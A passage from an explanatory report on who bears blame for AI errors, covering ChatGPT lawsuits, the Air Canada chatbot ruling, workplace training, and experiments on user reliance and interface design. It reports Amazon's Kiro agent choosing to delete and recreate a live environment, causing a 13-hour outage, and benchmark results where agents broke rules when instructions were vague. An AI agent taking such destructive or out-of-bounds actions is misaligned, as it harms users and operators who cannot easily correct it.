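The terms are poor evidence of "unforeseeable use", because a company can hardly prohibit something it has not foreseen. The 100 referrals suggest that OpenAI had tried to prevent such deaths, but also that the danger was visible in the conversations. A jury could find that Raine broke the terms and still decide that OpenAI was better able than a distressed 16-year-old to prevent his death.

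No court has settled these questions. A judge ordered a group of California cases over ChatGPT to be coordinated, although Raine's father opposed this. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central issue is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, so the families want the court to treat ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the court agrees, the families would probably have to prove that the company was careless.

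*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that the suits share large passages of text.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

A company that is neither the maker nor the user often decides where to put the AI and what to let it do. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. It told him he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada refused his claim but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today.

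Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". Low (2024), in *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada*, picks out this passage as one of the two most important in the decision. Many accounts say that Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity, but that was how the tribunal characterized the airline's argument.

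Air Canada also blamed the customer, Moffatt, arguing that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The chatbot had given him a link to the page, so he was able to check its answer, unlike many people with medical questions. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Relying on the chatbot was a cause of Moffatt's loss, but the tribunal did not think he was unreasonable to do so.

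The decision has limited weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The conversation also took place in the month ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably not a modern language model. But the reasoning applies however the chatbot worked, because it rests on Air Canada having offered the chatbot to customers as a source of information about the airline's own fares, which the company knew and the customer did not.

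### The employer, who sets the conditions

Employers have even more control over how their staff use AI. They choose the tool, decide which files it can reach and whether to provide training, and set the deadlines. Suppose a company expects an analyst to finish 12 reports in an eight-hour day, which leaves 40 minutes for each. If drafting with AI takes 25 minutes and checking takes another 25, the analyst cannot follow a rule to check everything. Although the analyst causes any error that gets through, the employer made it likely by setting that workload.

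The case for blaming the employee is stronger when the employer has set rules and provided training. In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), the employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe says that companies should treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline appropriate if an employee has had training, knows the policy and still sends a client hallucinated content without reviewing it. She distinguishes this from the case of an employee who followed the policy and double-checked the information but still made a mistake. Lapointe expects employers to find discipline harder to justify if they never set rules or provided training.

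The same article reports an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources, in which 43% of the employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. This does not show how often they deserve it, and Lapointe warns against equating blame with unfair discipline. But 41% of the heads of human resources believed many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI. An employee who is afraid to overrule a system but has to answer for its mistakes is in a moral crumple zone.

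In companies where the head of human resources shared responsibility for choosing which decisions to leave to people, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI, compared with 43% where human resources only advised. Companies that share this responsibility may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the policy itself may not have caused the difference.

### Amazon and the 13-hour outage

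Amazon was both the employer and the maker in an outage at its cloud division, AWS. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's AI agent Kiro change a system that customers use to track their costs, and the system went down for 13 hours. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval normally required for such changes. One senior employee called this and an earlier outage "entirely foreseeable".

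Amazon published a rebuttal blaming the interruption on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event was extremely limited, affected one service in one of its 39 regions and could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

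The two accounts differ more over what to call the events than over what happened. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the broad permissions would have done no harm if Kiro had chosen a different fix, so "user error" names only one of the two causes. In experiments, people tend to blame a machine more when it seems to act on its own, so reports that Kiro chose to delete the environment probably increased the blame placed on the AI. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, which gives it a reason to prefer the explanation that protects the product.

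The phrase "user error" also leaves unclear who made the error. Amazon did not say who had set up the access, so the engineer who ran Kiro may be taking the blame for somebody else's mistake. A beginner would have been even less likely than a professional engineer to notice that their permissions were too broad. On the other hand, the senior employee said that the engineers had let the agent work without intervening, which was a choice. But Amazon was also encouraging them to use AI, with a target for 80% of its developers to use it for coding at least once a week.

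A similar argument followed some outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Internal documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that, according to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Whoever deleted it may have been correcting a mistake or protecting the company's image.

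In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page the company had left on its internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which seems inconsistent with its own description of the tool's role. It also acknowledged that its systems had let the error do more damage than it should have.

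After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. Only Amazon, as the employer, could have made these changes, so it was well placed to prevent a repeat, whoever was at fault the first time. The changes do not prove that Amazon had been negligent, and US federal courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as evidence of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise delay making them.

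## Does teaching people about AI make their use safer?

After the December outage, Amazon gave its staff more training. Schools, governments and AI companies also promote lessons in using AI, hoping that people who understand it will make fewer mistakes. In trials, even short lessons have changed what people do, but lessons that make people more suspicious of wrong answers can also make them reject correct ones.

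### What the lessons teach

AI literacy courses usually teach how models work, how to write prompts, and how to check answers. Each of these subjects could prevent a different mistake.

Someone who learns that a model predicts plausible text has a reason not to treat it like a reference book. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues for this kind of teaching because users often do not know how an answer could be flawed. They cannot learn this from the scores that developers publish, since few people could say what 85% on a standard test for models means for a question about their lease.

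Lessons in prompt writing deal with underspecification. They could have reminded the woman with the gym membership to look up her notice period. They would do less for a participant in the Oxford trial who did not know that the location of the pain mattered.

A good prompt cannot prevent all of a model's errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar et al., who gave six models 300 made-up patient cases, each containing one false detail. On average, the models elaborated on the false detail 66% of the time. Prompts designed to prevent this lowered the rate to 44%.

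Lessons in checking are meant to help users catch whatever errors remain. They work best when a layperson can do the check, such as looking up a court case. Telling a café owner to check the security of a booking page achieves little if the owner cannot read code.

### A four-minute text for high-school students

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school in October 2024. Nineteen students, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT.

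Straight afterwards, the students tried eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong for half of them. Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

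The trial was small and could easily have missed a 20-point fall in how often participants accepted wrong answers, so it does not prove that the text was useless. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance, though the AI in those experiments was simulated.

Across both groups, students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer 69 times but then solved the puzzle themselves only 22 times. A lesson that persuades people to distrust an answer may still leave them unable to find a better one.

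### Why a trial has to count right answers too

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and the person accepts 90% of each kind, or 81 right answers and nine wrong ones. After a warning that chatbots make mistakes, the person accepts only 60% of each kind, or 54 right answers and six wrong ones.

A warning might cut a person's overreliance on AI by a third, so that they accept three fewer wrong answers, but also lead them to reject 27 right answers they would otherwise have accepted. A study that reported only the wrong answers would leave out that loss. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of drug doses but is unlikely to be true of recipes.

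A useful lesson would widen the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) looked for this effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment with 400 people in the US. Participants answered two hard questions from the Law School Admission Test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. Others saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

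The table compares these results with those of the Estonian trial. The American figures leave out cases where the participant's first answer already agreed with the advice.

| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian students, general introduction | 81% | 56% |
| Estonian students, full text | 63% | 49% |
| US adults, plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| US adults, disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
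| US adults, uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |

The disclaimer came closest to what a lesson should achieve, and it was the only design in the experiment that significantly improved the balance between the two rates. But the evidence is fragile, because the result was only just significant (p = 0.04) and the disclaimer brought no such improvement when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

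People who saw the highlighting rejected more wrong answers than people who saw plain advice (62% against 44%), but they also accepted fewer right ones (52% against 66%). If the AI were right in nine out of ten disagreements, people would make the right choice about 64% of the time with plain advice (0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.44) and 53% with highlighting (0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.62). The fall in the acceptance of right answers was not statistically significant, so this harm is uncertain. Still, experiments in which half of the advice is wrong make general distrust look much less harmful than it would be with a reliable chatbot.

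Underreliance also occurs outside experiments of this kind. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations that students had with ChatGPT about quiz questions. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong. This was more common than following an incorrect suggestion.

Practice with chatbots did not seem to solve the problem. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, about 30% of participants rarely or never used chatbots, and 19% used them daily. Frequent users had a better opinion of the advice, but how often participants used chatbots was not related to how they relied on the advice.

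### A two-hour workshop

A longer lesson with practical exercises had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how models work and fail, and practised judging prompts and answers. The other 40 had no workshop.

Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Unknown to the pupils, half of these prompts left out important information. The problems were on paper, so the pupils could not paste them into the chatbot.

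Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also scored slightly higher on their final answers, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The workshop pupils also accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts (74% compared with 79%). The researchers could not establish that the workshop had a larger effect on incomplete prompts than on complete ones, so the workshop may partly have made pupils warier of every prompt. Pupils without the workshop tended to get worse results when they replaced a complete prompt with their own, but workshop pupils did not.

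These results are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. One group may have been better at science to begin with. The results also exclude 27 workshop pupils who were absent on the day of the test and might have done worse than the rest.

The longest gap between lesson and test in these trials was two days, so they cannot show whether the effects last. The workshop also did not cover checking facts against other sources, which is what a person with a medical or legal question most needs to do.

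### Teaching people what not to ask

One way to avoid the trade-off is to teach people to judge their question instead of the answer. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. Some saw a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions and others saw an animation. Each took less than five minutes, according to the trial's entry in ANZCTR, a clinical trials register.

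Sydney Health Literacy Lab's lesson *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?* sorts questions by risk. It tells people they can ask ChatGPT to simplify information from a trusted source, but should avoid asking it to diagnose their symptoms.

On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask the riskier questions averaged about 3.1 without a lesson, 2.7 after the images and 2.4 after the animation. Their intention to ask the safer questions did not change. The lesson therefore discouraged only the riskier questions, unlike the text for Estonian students.

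Laypeople can usually tell whether they are asking for a diagnosis, even if they cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right. But Ayre and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not what they did when ill. The benefit also depends on where people go instead of ChatGPT. In the Oxford trial, people using their usual sources named more relevant conditions than people using a chatbot, but someone put off using ChatGPT might not ask anyone.

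### Prompt training at work

In the best-known randomised trial of prompt training at work, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, and gave some of those a short introduction to prompt writing as well (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023). The researchers designed one task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. On that task, about 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and about 60% of those who also had the training.

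On a task that suited GPT-4, the trained consultants produced slightly better work than the untrained ones. A company that measured only the quality of that work would have judged the training a success. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the same thing could happen with any model that is good at most of a job and bad at the rest.

More recent evidence from workplaces comes mainly from surveys. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* reports that workers without AI training were six times as likely as trained ones to say AI had made them less productive. People who already find AI useful may be more likely to sign up for a course, so this does not show that training helped. Zapier, which commissioned the survey, sells AI tools to businesses.

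### Can confidence grow faster than skill?

People can learn what a course teaches without getting better at related skills. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes trainees on a robotics programme who improved on the course's own quizzes but not on two general tests of AI literacy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who took a role-playing lesson scored higher than a control group on understanding AI, but not on recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them.

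Feeling better informed is even weaker evidence of skill. The Estonian students who read the full text believed they had learned more about using ChatGPT wisely than the other group, yet they rejected more of its right answers. Both groups were about equally confident in their puzzle answers, so the text did not make its readers more overconfident in that sense. The French pupils' opinions of AI and of their own familiarity with it were unrelated to how well they did (correlation 0.01).

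A survey by the software company WalkMe found that fewer employees now pretend to be experts in AI. Its chief executive, Dan Adika, suspects "unearned confidence", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*. This would fit the logic experiments, in which people who rated their AI literacy higher overestimated their scores slightly more. However, *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students who depended more on AI tended to have a higher opinion of their own abilities, and that this link was weaker among students with more AI literacy. The difference was tiny, accounting for less than 1% of the variation.

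None of these trials measured both confidence and skill before and after a course, so they cannot show that training raises confidence faster than skill.

Studies that compare people with different levels of AI literacy can't replace studies that test the effect of teaching it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) suggests that literacy helps people use answers more than it helps them write prompts. But this is based on one significant difference among 20 measures. If the measures were independent, there would be a 64% chance of finding at least one such difference by luck.

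*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* found that people with more AI literacy checked AI output more. After controlling for such habits, the study found no significant link between literacy itself and harmful overreliance. This is consistent with literacy helping only by getting people to check, but people who like checking may also be keener to learn about AI.

### What the law, schools and AI companies provide

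From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required companies that supply AI systems or use them in their work to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The wording now in force may differ from the original, so employers would need to check it.

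Even in its original form, Article 4 of the EU AI Act did not set a syllabus or require a test. It covered staff and others who use AI on a company's behalf, so it did not apply to people using AI at home, for example to ask about a headache.

There is little evidence on whether teaching people about AI makes their use safer. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital. Those who knew more about the legal rules on AI were more likely to follow the correct procedure when using an AI warning system. Nurses trained in AI governance also seemed to follow it more often, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups.

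UNESCO published a framework of AI skills for school students in 2024, and the European Commission and the OECD released a draft of their own in 2025. Both list what students should learn, but researchers can test their effect only after schools turn them into lessons. None of the trials described here evaluated either framework.

AI companies also produce teaching material. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* suggests exercises for teams, such as sending Claude at least three follow-up messages before accepting a result. The guide bases this on the finding that people who refine their requests also tend to question the model more, and it acknowledges that one may not cause the other. It does not test whether the exercises work.

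Follow-up messages could even do harm if people use them to supply facts they should have given at the start, since models do worse when details arrive one at a time. In another exercise, a team looks for errors in a document about a subject they know well. This is good practice for experts, but beginners most need to catch errors in subjects they do not know.

### Is poor checking a training problem?

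Cawley (2026) reports in TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. Other surveys are less extreme. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they had used AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. But the 66% would include people who skipped the check only once as well as those who never check.

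CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of over 1,000 US workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. That figure is hard to interpret because 59% of respondents had not used AI for work, according to the original report, Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap*.

Many workers lack training. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global, only 15.8% strongly agreed that they had received enough training to use AI tools effectively. The people in charge may need it most. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees.

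Most people already seem to know that AI needs checking. Only 17% of US adults in a survey by Connext Global (2026) called workplace AI reliable without human oversight. If people know they should check AI's output but still don't, teaching them more about hallucinations is unlikely to change much.

One obstacle is the work of checking AI output. The engineering professor Karen Feigh, quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people who write something themselves usually know when it is finished. People checking an AI's work do not know whether it contains an error or where to look, so they cannot easily tell when to stop. An analyst with 40 minutes per report would have this problem even after an excellent course.

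Motivating people to be accurate is not enough either. In the experiments with film questions, people paid for correct answers still did worse with AI than unpaid people did without it.

Knowledge of the subject, which a two-hour course on AI cannot teach, may help more than knowledge of AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students who knew more about programming were better at accepting an AI's correct suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones (correlation 0.37).

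Even years of specialist experience only partly protect people from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

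## Which interface designs prevent or limit users' mistakes?

Even very experienced radiologists accepted many of an AI's wrong suggestions, so knowledge and training cannot be the only protection. Designers can also make a chatbot ask for missing facts before it answers, show how far to trust an answer, or get users to think before they accept it. Agents can do damage before anyone checks their work, so the most useful designs for them limit the harm a mistake can do.

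### Asking before answering

Answering a clarifying question takes the user time, so the question is worth asking only if it is likely to prevent a bigger loss. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the loss from having to answer the question. If the answer would remove the risk of a wrong guess, the question is worth asking when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

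In the gym example, a wrong date costs £50. If the customer has to search the contract for ten minutes to find the notice period, answering the question costs £2 of their time, so it is worth asking if the guess has more than a 4% chance of being wrong. A customer who already knows the notice period can answer in 15 seconds, worth 5p, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. The same question costs more for someone who does not know the subject. Asking how to sign off the letter would rarely be worthwhile, because the customer can change that in seconds.

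Models have tended to answer ambiguous questions with a guess instead of a clarifying question. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?", which could refer to any of several films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so the recognition rate overstates how well they could tell the two apart. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

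Newer models vary widely in how often they ask users for missing information. In a test reported in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with information missing and had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, and by then an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess.

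Developers' tests may be part of the reason. *When and What to Ask* (2026) notes that the usual tests give a model a complete question and grade only its final answer, so it gains nothing by asking for clarification. However, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, estimated that between 16% and more than half of the questions in several widely used tests are underspecified. Models did better when the researchers rewrote these questions to fit the expected answers, but a chatbot cannot do this for a user unless the user's intended meaning is clear.

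Clarifying questions also have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be in place within a week. An AI assistant first asked half of them two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person then saw three answers that the researchers had prepared in advance, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one, the participant could install the lock as they wished, but it would arrive after two weeks.

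People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each of its answers, compared with 81 seconds for the other group. They accepted 76% of the correct answers unchanged, compared with 61%, but they also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. The gap between the two rates was similar in both groups (24 and 22 points), so the questions made people more likely to accept answers but not much better at telling good ones from bad. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the plans matched preferences people had just stated.

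People were more likely to miss errors in the parts of a plan the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with an error in those parts, compared with 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. After a question about installation, they may have assumed the assistant was handling the installation correctly.

Zheng and colleagues kept the number of errors the same in both groups, so they could not measure the main benefit of questions, which is that the model makes fewer errors. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of the faulty answers (1 − 0.39/0.52) to reduce the number that people accept. Good questions might well prevent that many when users leave out as much as they did in the Oxford trial. Most of the participants used AI every day or every week, so beginners could respond differently.

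### Doubts, sources and contradictions

A standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" appears beside every answer, so it cannot help users pick out the wrong ones. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, an answer with the notice beside it still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot instead marked 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones as uncertain, a marked answer would have a 40% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one would have about a 5% chance.

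Notices are easy to add, and they may help people who have never heard that chatbots invent things. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested helped with some questions, but participants saw it for only a few minutes. Regular users see the same line every day and may stop reading it.

In a 2024 experiment by Kim and co-authors, cited by Zheng and colleagues, people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Such phrases help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers. Otherwise people also reject correct ones, as they seemed to when Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words.

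In a later experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the use of explanations and sources in chatbot answers. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Each person saw both right and wrong answers, and these came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
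|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The rates in the last column are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a good design should.

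The best combination of explanations and sources depends on how reliable the chatbot is. If it were right nine times out of ten, people would get the right answer 74% of the time with both, 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither. If it were right only half the time, sources alone would work slightly better than the other options.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. People who click may also be more careful in general, and even they usually answered wrongly. The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. A link to an irrelevant page could make an answer look trustworthy without helping the reader correct it.

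People are more likely to check an AI's answer if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. A tenant is therefore more likely to check a chatbot's claim about a lease if the chatbot shows the relevant clause than if it links to all 40 pages.

Contradictions in an explanation can also alert people to an error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally, so those questions may have differed from the others in other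 ways.

A chatbot could reveal more contradictions by answering a question several times and showing where the answers differ. This would have shown users that a DeepSeek model gave three different birthdays for Kalai. But it requires more computing and gives users more to read, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt people so that they think before accepting an AI's advice. The classic test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which predates modern chatbots. The 199 participants whose results were analysed looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer,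 waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI managed 49% on the same questions. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference. Showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure was not significantly better than showing an explanation alone.

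Forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct choices from 2% to 11% in that group, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, which was not a significant change. The design may therefore be less helpful to the people it is intended for, who don't check the AI's answers.

In this experiment, users rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them often (3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8), although later papers often repeat that users dislike them. The more people liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so companies that choose designs by customer satisfaction may choose ones that do less to prevent mistakes.

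Results with newer systems are mixed. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a chatbot that offered only guidance on an essay until the writer had stated a position and one supporting argument. After that, it could also write text. The 398 participants, nearly all graduates, then judged, without AI's help, eight AI-written passages, four of which contained a flaw.

People who had used this chatbot judged the passages in about 17 minutes, compared with 22 for users of an ordinary one, but they found about as many flaws. They had spent almost five minutes longer on the essay, so they saved no time overall, and they reported more effort. Chatbot text made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% for the other group. The design kept people more involved in their writing, but there is no sign that it made them better at detecting errors.

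*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, which agrees with the 2021 result.

Forcing designs can also annoy users. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried six designs on 24 people. One hid the chatbot's reply unless the user held down four keys at once, and another required users to draft their own answer first. All six increased workload and the time people took, but also made people feel that the writing was more their own. The study measured how much people remembered, not whether they caught mistakes.

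### Showing people what their prompt left out

Few designs help users see how their own prompt contributed to a bad answer. One of the six designs from Chen and Gero rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, to make people explain what they wanted. But the gym customer could write 20 words about rude staff and broken showers without mentioning the notice period.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan as well as a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered how the result would differ if a step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two exercises did not help further.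 Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, however.

A plan for the gym letter might include the step "set the end date one month from today". A customer who has to look for assumptions in that plan might notice the one month, which the finished letter would hide. Someone who has never heard of notice periods could still miss it, so the chatbot could state its guess in a line such as "You did not mention a notice period, so this letter assumes one month."

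This takes the reader a few seconds. Su and Cardie's results suggest that models can often recognise such gaps when prompted to. The list would have to be short, because people would soon skip a page of assumptions as they skip a standing notice. It is also unclear whether such a line would change whom people blame, because Ghosh and colleagues measured people's reliance on the AI, not what they thought had caused a bad result.

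### Learning from errors

People who see an AI fail should rely on it less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) examined how much less. In the study, 577 US adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from someone else's prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

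Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool with their own prompts, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool keeps succeeding at the same rate |
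|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column, which is the success rate times 50 cents, falls by 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. Participants may have expected their own prompts to work less well than the ones they had watched, but even if they expected only 60% as many successes, their bids should have fallen from 27 cents to 15. They may also have arrived with firm opinions about AI that ten examples would not completely change.

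The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The difference was small and not significant (23 cents compared with 25). But after five failures on easy diagrams, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid nine cents less than those who did at least weekly. Newcomers may therefore react more strongly to mistakes on easy tasks, though the analysis was exploratory and reading about AI is not the same as using it.

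Participants could learn from the errors because the screen showed which attempts had failed and then gave the total. A programming tool could keep a similar tally of failed tests. A health chatbot has no such record to show because it rarely gets feedback on which of its answers were wrong.

### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent can produce exactly the result a user asked for but cause harm along the way that the user doesn't see. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a folder. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each task with complete instructions and in six versions where something was vague or missing, for a total of 20,160 runs.

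| Instructions | Task completed | Stayed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

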